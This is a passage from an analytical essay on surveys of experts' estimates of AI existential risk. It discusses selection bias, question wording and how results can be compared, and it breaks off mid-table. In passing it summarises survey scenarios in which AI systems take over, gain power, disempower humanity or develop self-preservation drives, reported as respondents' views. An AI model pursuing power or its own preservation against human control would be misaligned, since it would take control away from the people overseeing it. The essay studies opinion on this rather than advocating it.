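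A follow-up that put more effort into reaching fewer people would be more informative. A team could pick 300 of the 2023 non-respondents at random and ask them a single question by telephone or at a conference. If 200 answered and 30% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, the best estimate for everyone invited would be about 31%. Ignoring random error, the worst-case bounds would narrow from 6–91% to 23–51%.

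## Self-selection into research communities and audiences

Selection would shape a survey's results even if everyone invited responded and there was no non-response bias, because people choose their field before they are surveyed. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to look for jobs in AI safety. Those who think it is safe or beneficial may be more likely to help build it, while their worried colleagues may leave for other work.

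When people concerned about catastrophe take safety jobs, they can make up most of the small safety field while barely changing the mix of opinion in the rest of machine learning. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 people trained in machine learning are concerned about catastrophe. If 100 of them and 20 of the others take safety jobs, 83% of the safety field is concerned, while the share among the remaining 9,880 is 19%, down from 20%. If a quarter of the remaining concerned people then left AI altogether because they did not want to help build something they feared, the share would drop to about 15%. These departures are also harder to notice, because people who leave AI don't appear on survey invitation lists.

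Self-selection doesn't make a survey wrong about what a field believes. If 83% of safety researchers are concerned, a survey that reports 83% is accurate. But the figure can mislead a reader who treats it as evidence about the risk itself, because in this example the researchers were concerned before they had any special knowledge.

A person's job also doesn't reliably indicate what they believe. Jasmine Sun is a journalist who has spent time among Silicon Valley's AI researchers. In the introduction to an interview with Sun, Zershaaneh Qureshi writes that some of these researchers think their technology might kill everyone and are building it anyway.

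### The audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same survey before and after the event, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

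They adapted their main question from ESPAI's question on extinction or disempowerment. Of the attendees, 129 answered before the event and 113 afterwards, and the analysis covers the 89 whose two sets of answers could be matched. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down, and 54 stayed the same.

Kestin and Soares list several possible reasons why their audience started so far above the 5% median of ESPAI's 2023 respondents. These include self-selection, two years of progress in AI, and the fact that most attendees were not AI researchers. Attendees also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out some ways humanity might avoid a disaster. Finally, attendees picked from seven bands, whereas ESPAI's respondents wrote in a number.

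The bands may have affected answers more than they seem to, because each came with a description in words. The 20–40% band was described as "possible but unlikely". An attendee who thought of extinction in roughly those terms, and had no number in mind, might well have chosen that band, although it starts at four times the ESPAI median.

Another question on the survey shows more clearly who came. Before the event, 93% of attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The selection factor for attending and answering was nearly 6 if the audience came from a population like the voters, and about 20 if it came from one like the undergraduates. The voters are probably the better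 comparison, since only four of the 89 attendees were undergraduates and about half worked outside academia. Part of the difference may also be because opinion has changed since those polls. Even so, selection into this audience was probably much stronger than anything plausible for ESPAI, where a factor of 1.5 would be fairly high.

How much attendees changed their minds depended on what they already knew. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

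| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, too few to interpret. The rise among newcomers is better supported, but the arguments are only one of several possible causes. No comparison group heard a different talk. The speaker was one of the two people running the survey, and attendees who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may include some who left unpersuaded. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the mean rise among everyone who answered beforehand was about 4.4 points instead of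 6.4.

The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot may have underrated their earlier knowledge, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and the rest.

### Prior thought and concern

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought less. The reported difference was much larger on the question about long-run outcomes.

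That larger difference is doubtful. The 71% reported for people who had thought more is probably a mistake, and a second table by Grace and colleagues gives a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in both groups. The tables are also inconsistent about extremely good outcomes. In one, only 41% of those who had thought more gave such an outcome a chance above 10%, so their median can't have been higher than 10%. The other gives their median as 15%. The link between thought and concern is probably real, but the medians of 9% and 5% are better evidence for it, and they are not very far apart.

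One explanation is that studying the arguments makes people more concerned, in which case the 9% is the better-informed estimate. Another is that people who are already concerned spend more time on the subject, in which case the 9% mostly reflects who was interested. Grace and colleagues mention both possibilities and do not choose between them. Both could be true, since a slightly worried person might read about the subject, become more worried and read more.

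In the Harvard results, familiarity had no significant correlation with attendees' estimates before the event. If either explanation held for the general public, one would expect the more familiar attendees to have started with higher estimates. Self-selection may have hidden this pattern. People who had read a lot about AI risk might have come out of professional interest, but those who had read almost nothing needed some other reason to attend an event about human extinction, and worry is a likely one. The sample is also too small to detect a correlation much below 0.2.

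The newcomers' estimates rose after an hour of argument and discussion, though this shows only what can happen among people willing to attend. The increase may not last. The more familiar attendees had presumably heard similar arguments before, yet they didn't arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers. The effect may fade, or people who keep reading may come across good objections.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

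A research team could ask everyone starting a doctorate in machine learning to estimate the risk, and ask again five years later. If the students who went into safety were more worried than their classmates at the start, selection would explain at least that part of the later gap. If they started out equally worried, something about the work must have changed their minds, though not necessarily the arguments, since a new job also brings new colleagues and a new employer. The same survey would show whether people who join AI companies start out less worried than others or become so.

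Randomly assigning researchers to read arguments about AI risk would control for the influence of colleagues. The team could take a random sample of machine-learning authors, pay half to read the best arguments on both sides and the other half to read something unrelated, and survey everyone a month later. If the first group read only one side, the experiment would mostly measure how persuasive one essay is. With 500 people in each group, the difference in the share who give extinction at least a 10% chance would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. AI Impacts already assigns questions to respondents at random, so it could cheaply run a crude version by showing some respondents a summary of the arguments before the extinction question and others after it. This version would miss any effect that takes more than a few minutes of thought.

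Competition for training places offers a third opportunity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, which pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Many applicants must therefore narrowly miss out. Both they and the people who narrowly got in cared enough about safety to apply, so a later difference in concern between the two groups would probably be due to the training and what followed from it. The comparison would not measure how the arguments affect researchers who would never apply.

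### Whose expertise counts

The case for giving more weight to safety specialists is that they know the arguments. Many have spent years studying how an AI system might come to pursue unintended goals and what might prevent that. Skill at making a classifier more accurate doesn't obviously help in judging whether a much more capable system would stay under human control.

Specialists in AI risk are people whom the arguments convinced. Everyone interviewed for AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* was concerned about AI risk and spent at least some of their working time trying to reduce it. The same concern and work that made them experts also made them unlikely to think the evidence weak. Suppose that 200 researchers study the arguments carefully for a year, and that 50 are convinced and take jobs in safety while the other 150 return to their previous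 work. A survey of specialists would find all 50 convinced, even though the arguments had failed to persuade three quarters of the people who studied them. To measure how persuasive the arguments are to informed people, a survey would also have to include the other 150.

The specialists' opinions are also not fully independent of one another. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction, helped shape their decision to join the field. People drawn in by the same writings are likely to share some assumptions, and therefore some mistakes. They may also have friends and funders in common, and a funder is unlikely to keep paying for work on a risk it has stopped believing in. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how AI models work internally, compares academics' suspicion of the community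 to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Shared mistakes limit how much one can learn by asking more people. If the errors in any two people's estimates have a correlation of *r*, then the average of *n* estimates is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

estimates with unrelated errors. With a correlation of 0.2, the 59 safety leaders surveyed in 2026 would count as about five independent people. The formula applies to machine-learning authors too. Even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI to about 20. Nobody knows the true correlation in either group, though it is probably higher among people who work in a small community and read the same essays.

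Machine-learning researchers have a different claim to expertise, which is that they know how the systems work. In 2023, 55% of the ESPAI respondents who were asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research to a large extent or almost entirely. The question was about people in general, so the result doesn't show what respondents thought of safety specialists, who often have the same technical training.

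Researchers with more experience in the field are slightly less concerned. Among ESPAI respondents who had been in their area for at least 20 years, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Perhaps researchers learn over time to distrust dramatic predictions. But people who entered AI two decades ago may have been different to begin with, or the worried ones may have since left, so this result needs the same kind of follow-up study as the link between thought and concern.

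These researchers depend on AI for their careers and incomes. This gives them a strong reason not to conclude that their work endangers humanity, because they would then have to consider giving it up. Kestin and Soares suggest that career selection and intuitions about how easily alignment can be solved could push AI researchers' estimates down, while a better understanding of the technical difficulties could push them up.

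If income had a large effect, industry respondents might give lower estimates of risk, because their salaries depend most directly on AI. On ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes, they were a little more hopeful than academics, giving a median probability of 30% rather than 25% to an outcome that was good on balance. Both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. This is a weak test, because academics also rely on AI for grants and prestige, and many hope to move to industry. Safety specialists also have a financial interest in the risk being taken seriously.

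Neither group has much claim to forecasting expertise. Grace and colleagues say this about their own respondents, and working in safety doesn't by itself make anyone better at forecasting. No survey can therefore settle how much weight each group deserves. That specialists are selected by belief is a good reason to be cautious about their probabilities, but not to ignore their arguments, which a reader can assess without knowing how many people accept them.

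### Palisade's interviews with laboratory staff

Interviews are one way to hear those arguments, as long as readers don't treat the participants as a representative sample of the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, warns that everyone approached for an interview already accepted to some degree that AI is an existential risk.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them, is similarly open about a more prominent project, a set of video interviews it published in 2026 with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the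 chance at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

Palisade states in its FAQ that the sample is not representative, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. It approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and members of safety teams were over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 of them. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Employees who disagree with Coxon may have been less willing to give Palisade an interview.

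The interviews still show that belief and employment are loosely connected. Nanda said he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. A survey of current staff would include Nanda and miss Ladish, although both take the danger seriously.

Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of what she says because the laboratory pays her. She was responding to the charge that talk of extinction is marketing, since a product powerful enough to destroy the world sounds impressive. If that were true, a salary from an AI company would push estimates of the risk up, whereas the usual worry about machine-learning researchers is that it pushes them down.

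## What respondents understand by "alignment" and "catastrophe"

Researchers who take the same survey may interpret its questions differently. Two people with the same beliefs can give very different answers if only one of them counts a certain outcome as a catastrophe. The word "alignment" also means different things in different parts of AI research.

### Russell's argument in ESPAI

To ask about alignment, ESPAI describes it to respondents by summarizing an argument from a 2014 essay by Stuart Russell. He warned that a system pursuing its stated goal very effectively will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme. For example, if a company tells a highly capable system to shorten delivery times and forgets to mention road safety, the system could cause many deaths while following its instructions perfectly.

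Grace and colleagues asked whether this argument identifies an important problem, how hard the problem is compared with others in AI, and how valuable it is to work on today. In 2023, 41% called the problem very important and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. Most thought it harder (36%) or much harder (21%) than other problems, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on now.

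These answers don't necessarily conflict. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2060 may doubt that today's work will apply to the systems built then, and someone who thinks a problem is very hard may expect a year of work on it to achieve little. Respondents may also have found the argument sensible without caring much about it. ESPAI had no question about respondents' reasons, so its results can't separate these explanations.

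The 54% isn't the share of researchers who fear that AI will escape human control, because Russell's argument also fits milder failures, such as a video site whose recommendations keep people watching, as its owners asked, but leave them miserable. Other answers from 2023 suggest that a takeover by machines was not most respondents' main worry. Grace and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios for the next thirty years by how many respondents found them extremely concerning. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh, just behind biased AI systems making injustice worse. Systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing humans' role in decisions came tenth. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario can deserve concern for being likely or for being disastrous, and that their results can't show which. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some AI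 systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to gain power.

"AI safety research" is an even broader term. The 70% of respondents who wanted society to prioritize it more had read a definition that covered any AI-related research aimed mainly at minimizing risks from AI systems, with examples ranging from making algorithms easier to interpret to policy research. Half of the 2023 respondents also saw an example about detecting and reducing bias, which made no significant difference to their answers. Perhaps they already had a broad idea of safety research, or perhaps they skimmed the examples. The 70% doesn't measure how many wanted more work on alignment in particular.

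### Three meanings of "alignment"

In machine translation, alignment means matching the words in a sentence to the corresponding words in its translation. This meaning is older than the ones now common in discussions of AI risk. It would be familiar to many respondents to the 2022 NLP survey, since 26% of them had recently worked on machine translation and multilinguality.

People who build chatbots usually use "alignment" to mean the training that makes a language model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Before this training, the model only predicts which text is likely to come next, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers correct this by training it further on feedback about which answers are better. Michael and colleagues mention one such technique, Constitutional AI, among the new methods behind leading models. Much of its feedback comes from an AI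 system that follows a set of written principles.

Safety researchers often use "alignment" in a more ambitious sense, to mean the problem of making sure that systems more capable than people still do what people want. One of Bensinger's respondents in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* feared that "maybe alignment always comes at the cost of capability", and that solving it might be impossible. Neither fear makes sense if alignment means matching words. A chatbot developer might also find the first fear odd, because much of a model's usefulness comes from training it to follow instructions.

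A developer could therefore say that alignment is going well and a safety researcher could say that nobody has solved it, even if they agreed about every fact. A survey that asked how worried people were about alignment would mix answers based on different meanings of the word. None of the 32 statements in the NLP survey used the word, so this problem doesn't affect its results, but they also don't directly measure what NLP researchers think of alignment in any of these senses.

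### Bensinger's two questions

Bensinger's 2021 survey of safety researchers also described the problem, in two ways. Respondents estimated how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and then because of AI systems not doing or optimizing "what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

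He had to explain what "enough" research would be. In a note, he asked respondents to imagine ten thousand top researchers, simulated as brains running on computers, who work on safety for what they experience as 200 years before anyone builds AGI. The first question compares our future with that of a world that made such an effort, not with a perfect future.

Some respondents gave very different answers to the two questions. One answered 20% and 90%, explaining that safety research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another answered 26% and 66% and gave several reasons for the gap, including that a developer might apply a good solution badly or ignore it, and that competition might reward companies that skip it. A third gave a higher answer to the first question than to the second, 10% and 5%, because they thought such a huge research effort might also prevent disasters caused by failures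 of coordination, such as nuclear war or climate change.

Four respondents said how their answer would change if they interpreted a question differently.

| Answer | Interpretation used | Alternative interpretation | Answer under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (first question) | The ideal researchers hand over a blueprint, which the builders of AGI may ignore | The ideal researchers build the first AGI themselves | About 30% |
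| 50% (second question) | Includes futures in which AI never becomes capable enough to deliver what people want | Counts only systems that are capable but misaligned | About 15% |
| 56% (second question) | AI systems do things that are bad for the future as a whole | AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted | 38% |
| 96% (second question) | Counts a disaster as unintended even if the people deploying the system did not care | Does not count such a disaster | 85% |

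I wouldn't call any of these answers mistakes. The third respondent set aside the literal meaning of the question, but for a good reason. If the people deploying an AI system have bad intentions, the world may be better off if the system disobeys them.

Replacing the last three answers with their alternatives would lower the survey's mean on the second question by only about 1.5 percentage points, from roughly 40%, but this counts only the people who volunteered a second number. Those three would have lowered their answers by 21 points on average, more than the difference between the means of the 2020 and 2021 surveys. They probably commented because the interpretation changed their answers so much, so the effect on a typical respondent was likely smaller.

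Other respondents pointed out ambiguities without giving a second number. One asked whether "wanted" referred to people's current values or to the values they would hold after reflection. Another noted that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been might be a ruined world, or a wonderful one that could have been even better. That person answered 20% to both questions as a compromise between the two readings.

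### Familiarity with safety concepts

Bensinger's respondents knew the subject well enough to notice these distinctions. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many other AI researchers have had little exposure to the ideas behind them. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (10%). Most people on his list had published at NeurIPS. He added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship with which he was affiliated. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or roughly ten people, worked in AI safety.

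Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table shows the share who had at most heard of each concept. It leaves out the two easiest machine-learning concepts, which almost everyone knew.

| Concept | Rough meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to do what people intend | 33% | 30% |
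| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data | 43% | 26% |
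| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend directly on each other | 41% | 44% |

According to the paper's summary, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. This conflicts with the table, in which 37% knew at least a little about the concept and so must have heard of it.

Not knowing a term is weak evidence of not knowing the idea. Respondents rated themselves more familiar with the alignment problem than with empirical risk minimization, although many who didn't recognize the second term had presumably trained models by that method. Likewise, a researcher may have thought about whether an AI system would resist being switched off without ever learning the phrase "instrumental convergence". The ratings could also overstate familiarity. Someone who trains chatbots to follow instructions might claim to know the alignment problem well but mean a different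 problem from the one that worries safety researchers.

Field then looked at which opinions went together and found two outlooks. People with the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People with the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. They were more familiar with safety concepts and more likely to work in safety.

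Safety researchers differed most from the others on whether people overstate the catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The safety researchers' average comes from only about ten people, most of them from one fellowship, so it may not be typical of the safety field.

The two outlooks are tendencies, and many people don't fit either neatly. Field's diagram connects two opinions if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one opinion accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These respondents might believe that the danger is real but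 usually exaggerated, or they might have had smaller catastrophes in mind for one statement than for the other.

### How the catastrophe questions differ

The questions behind the best-known figures differ in how bad the event must be, what must cause it, when it must happen and how people answer. The table sets them side by side. The Delphi study is the one in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. (In a Delphi study, experts usually see a summary of the group's answers and then have a chance to revise their own.)

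| Survey | How bad | Cause | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP survey, 2022 | At least as bad as all-out nuclear war | Decisions by AI or machine-learning systems | This century | Agree or disagree that it is plausible |
| ESPAI, long-run outcomes | "Extremely bad", with extinction as the example | The existence of machines that outperform humans at every task, which respondents must assume | None | A share of 100% divided among five outcomes |
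| ESPAI, extinction, version 1 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Future AI advances | None | Any probability |
| ESPAI, extinction, version 2 | Same as version 1 | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | Any probability |
| ESPAI, extinction, version 3 | Same as version 1 | Future AI advances | 100 years | Any probability |
| Safety researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | AI, including misuse and wars that AI makes worse | None | A probability from a list |
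| Safety researchers, 2021, first question | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | Too little technical safety research | None | Any probability |
| Safety researchers, 2021, second question | Same as the first question | AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | None | Any probability |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Anything | 2100 | A probability |
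| Delphi study | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Each of 24 AI risks separately | Five years | A probability for each risk |

The Delphi study has by far the lowest threshold, since a single severe hurricane can cause more than $100 billion in damage. The other questions can't be ranked simply by severity. A war that killed a billion people would meet the NLP survey's standard but would not count as an existential catastrophe if humanity fully recovered. A peaceful future in which people live comfortably but achieve only a tiny fraction of what they could have would count in the 2021 survey but not in the NLP survey.

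Even the term "existential catastrophe" covers more than many readers would expect. In the 2020 survey, Clarke and colleagues described five ways AI could cause one. In the first, a single hostile system takes over and leaves a future with "very little of what we value". In the second, influence-seeking systems cause humans to go extinct or "permanently lose all influence over the future". But in the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humanity permanently loses only "some influence". A respondent could reasonably consider this third outcome quite likely and extinction very unlikely.

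When asked to assume that an AI catastrophe had occurred, 96% of respondents gave at least one of the five scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Some also described their own scenarios, most of which nobody had written about publicly. Two safety researchers who both put the overall risk at 20% may therefore be worried about very different events.

### The effect of ESPAI's wording

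ESPAI provides the best evidence on wording because it randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of its extinction question. In 2023, 47% of those who received version 1 gave a probability of at least 10%. The share was 51% for version 2, which named human inability to control AI as the cause, and 41% for version 3, which added a 100-year deadline.

Version 2 should have produced lower answers than version 1, because losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The difference between 47% and 51% is within the margin of error of about five points, but the 2022 medians differed in the same direction, at 5% for version 1 and 10% for version 2. Naming a specific cause may make the event easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. Respondents who received version 1 may have tried to think of a mechanism, failed to find a convincing one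 and given a low number.

Adding a 100-year limit to the question lowered the share of respondents giving at least 10% by only six percentage points. Respondents who take the risk seriously therefore seem to imagine an AI catastrophe happening within a century.

Answers to the long-run question were lower than answers to any version of the extinction question. Only 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for version 1. Grace and colleagues consider the results close, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. The medians support this, but the means are quite far apart. If anything, the long-run question should have had the higher mean, because it counted any extremely bad outcome and asked people to assume that machines would one day outperform them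 at everything.

One likely reason is the answer format. To give 20% to an extremely bad outcome on the long-run question, respondents had to take those 20 points from the other four outcomes. On the extinction question, they could write 20% without considering other outcomes. Some respondents may also have thought of disempowerment as bad but not extremely bad. A person might not mind if wise and benevolent machines ran the world, even permanently.

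Question format can affect people without technical training far more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's wording, and were much lower when they saw examples of how likely rare events are. The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to probabilities, but ESPAI has not tested this.

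### What NLP researchers had in mind

The NLP survey had a comment box after each group of statements, and the catastrophe item drew a lot of criticism. The comments showed that respondents had quite different events in mind. Some called it ridiculous that AI would cause a nuclear war, because nobody would let it control the "big red button". Others thought that a mistake by an AI system with only a minor advisory role could have catastrophic consequences if the political situation were tense enough.

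Both groups were thinking about AI starting a nuclear war, although the statement mentioned nuclear war only as a measure of severity. The statement also covered other catastrophes of that severity, such as an engineered pandemic, if an AI system's decisions caused them. People who rejected the statement because they were thinking about AI launching nuclear weapons might have agreed with it if the comparison had been with the Black Death.

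Other respondents thought the comparison was too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates the share who are seriously concerned about negative effects of AI. That is probably true, but the survey's critics could also argue that 36% is an overestimate, since it includes people who only weakly agreed.

A fourth group objected to the word "decisions". They argued that people are responsible for whatever an AI system does, because people choose its training data, its design, how to test it and where to use it. Someone with this view could expect a terrible AI disaster and still disagree with the statement on principle.

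The survey's other answers suggest that many of those who agreed were not thinking of superhuman machines. Michael and colleagues statistically grouped opinions that tend to go together, and agreement with the catastrophe item was one of the five strongest members of a group they call "deep learning pessimism". The other four were the beliefs that research on explaining AI models is mostly on the wrong track, that research on interpreting them is too, and that most NLP research is scientifically dubious, along with doubt that the field will do good in future. Respondents with these opinions may well fear that someone will put an unreliable system in charge of something important.

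But this group of opinions accounted for only 5% of the variation in the answers. Respondents who agreed with the catastrophe item were also more likely to think that AGI should be a priority and that recent models are steps towards it. The 36% therefore probably includes both people who worry that AI will be too capable and people who worry that it will not be capable enough for the tasks it performs.

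### One person's answers to every survey

An invented respondent shows how much the questions alone can matter. Marta is an NLP researcher who is certain that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. She divides the long-run possibilities as follows:

- 3%: AI systems escape human control, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Of this, 2% is for the period before 2100 and 1% for a time more than a century away.
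- 1%: people deliberately use AI to bring about the same result before 2100.
- 30%: AI systems pursue easily measured targets instead of what their owners wanted. People live comfortably and stay in charge, but the future is worth only a small fraction of what it could have been.
- 66%: AI causes no lasting loss on that scale.

Marta also gives probabilities for three other events. She thinks there is an 8% chance that a faulty AI warning system will this century start a nuclear war from which humanity recovers. She gives a 2% chance that causes unrelated to AI will lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a 40% chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cause more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

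She now answers every survey truthfully.

| Survey | Marta's answer | How she gets it | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP survey, 2022 | Agree | 2% + 8% = 10%, which she considers plausible | 36% agreed |
| ESPAI 2023, long-run outcomes | 4% | 3% + 1% | Median 5% |
| ESPAI 2023, extinction, version 1 | 4% | 3% + 1% | Median 5% |
| ESPAI 2023, extinction, version 2 | 3% | Loss of control only | Median 10% |
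| ESPAI 2023, extinction, version 3 | 3% | 2% + 1% | Median 5% |
| Safety researchers, 2020 | 34% | 3% + 1% + 30% | Median 10% |
| Safety researchers, 2021, second question | 33% | 3% + 30% | Median 30% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | 5% | 2% + 1% + 2% | Median 25% |
| Delphi study, if it asked about cyberattacks | 40% | Her estimate for the next five years | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

In the 2020 survey, Marta's estimate is more than three times the median, which makes her look like one of the more alarmed people in the safety community. In the 2026 survey, her answer matches the lowest anyone gave. On ESPAI she seems a little calmer than the typical machine-learning author, but in the NLP survey she is in the minority who consider a catastrophe plausible.

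Most of the difference comes from the 30% she gives to a comfortable but disappointing future. That outcome counts as an existential catastrophe if the term includes losing most of the future's potential value, but it doesn't count as extinction or disempowerment. If Marta had taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or something close to it, her answer in 2020 would have been 4% instead of 34%. Her answer to the NLP survey would also change, to "disagree", if she took "plausible" to mean "likely".

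Real people are less consistent than Marta. Many of Bensinger's respondents said their numbers were uncertain or unstable, and few people keep a list of separate probabilities to add up for each question. Some may have one general level of worry and give a similar number whatever the wording, which would make the surveys more comparable than this example suggests. Others may be influenced by details that should not matter, as the results for ESPAI's second version suggest.

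### Documented and suspected misreadings

Most of the direct evidence that some respondents misunderstood questions concerns subjects other than catastrophe. About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered ESPAI's timing questions in 2023 gave impossible answers, such as a higher chance that AI would reach a milestone within ten years than within twenty. Some seem to have thought the three probabilities should add up to 100%. For each of the survey's eleven scenarios, between 2 and 22 people chose "I don't understand".

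The team removed only two answers to the extinction question, because they were below 0% or above 100%. This doesn't show that nearly everyone understood the question. Researchers can spot a mistake when someone gives an impossible sequence of probabilities, but an answer of 5% looks the same whether the respondent was thinking of extinction, disempowerment or mass unemployment.

The comments in the NLP and 2021 surveys are also direct evidence, because respondents explained how they had interpreted a question. The comments show that interpretations differed, but not how common each one is.

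Michael and colleagues also suspect that some respondents took "plausible" to mean merely possible and others took it to mean likely, but they do not report any comments that confirm this. They suspect, too, that people who were answering quickly replaced a hard question with an easier one. For example, instead of judging whether AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, respondents may have asked themselves whether AI would soon make life very strange.

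One organiser guessed that some people in the 2020 survey confused existential catastrophe with extinction. There is less support for the suspicion that people who gave very high estimates in 2021 were assuming alignment would fail, because the respondent who answered 98% and 96% left a detailed comment that made sense as an estimate of how likely failure was, rather than assuming it.

Survey teams try to find wording problems in advance. Michael and colleagues tested their survey on about 26 people, asked them in group calls which statements seemed leading or unclear, and changed the wording in response. Grace and colleagues tested their new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. These trials can catch wording that confuses almost everyone, but a trial with 26 people may easily miss a reading that only one respondent in twenty would choose.

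A randomized experiment could measure what "plausible" means to NLP researchers. One group would see the original statement, a second would see a statement that a catastrophe is at least 1% likely, and a third would see one that it is at least 10% likely. If the first group agreed about as often as the second, "plausible" would mean little more than "possible" to most of them. The 2022 survey was too small for this. Split three ways, it would have had 109 people in each group, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups would have been about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, it would be about four.

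## Comparing and combining results across surveys

Two surveys can report different levels of concern because they word their questions differently, cover different populations, attract different members of those populations, or take place at different times. When they differ in all four ways, the gap between their results alone can't show how much each difference contributed.

Before the event, the Harvard audience's mean estimate was about 34 points above the mean in the 2023 ESPAI. Perhaps 15 of those points arose because most attendees were not AI researchers, 10 because the event attracted worried people, 5 because the question was changed, and 4 because two years had passed. A split of 5, 20, 2 and 7 among the same four causes would fit the results equally well.

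Question format alone can produce a large gap between results. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents in which year the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task would reach 50%. They asked the others how likely this was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date was 17 years away under the first format and 34 years away under the second. If one team had used only the first format and another only the second, readers might have concluded that one group of researchers expected human-level AI twice as soon as the other. ESPAI used both formats in 2022 and 2023, so Grace and colleagues could tell that forecasts really had moved. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was closer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

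### Pairs of surveys with something in common

Two surveys are easier to compare if they share a date, a population or a question, because whatever they share can't explain a difference in their results. The table lists four such pairs.

| Pair | Results | What they share | What differs | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
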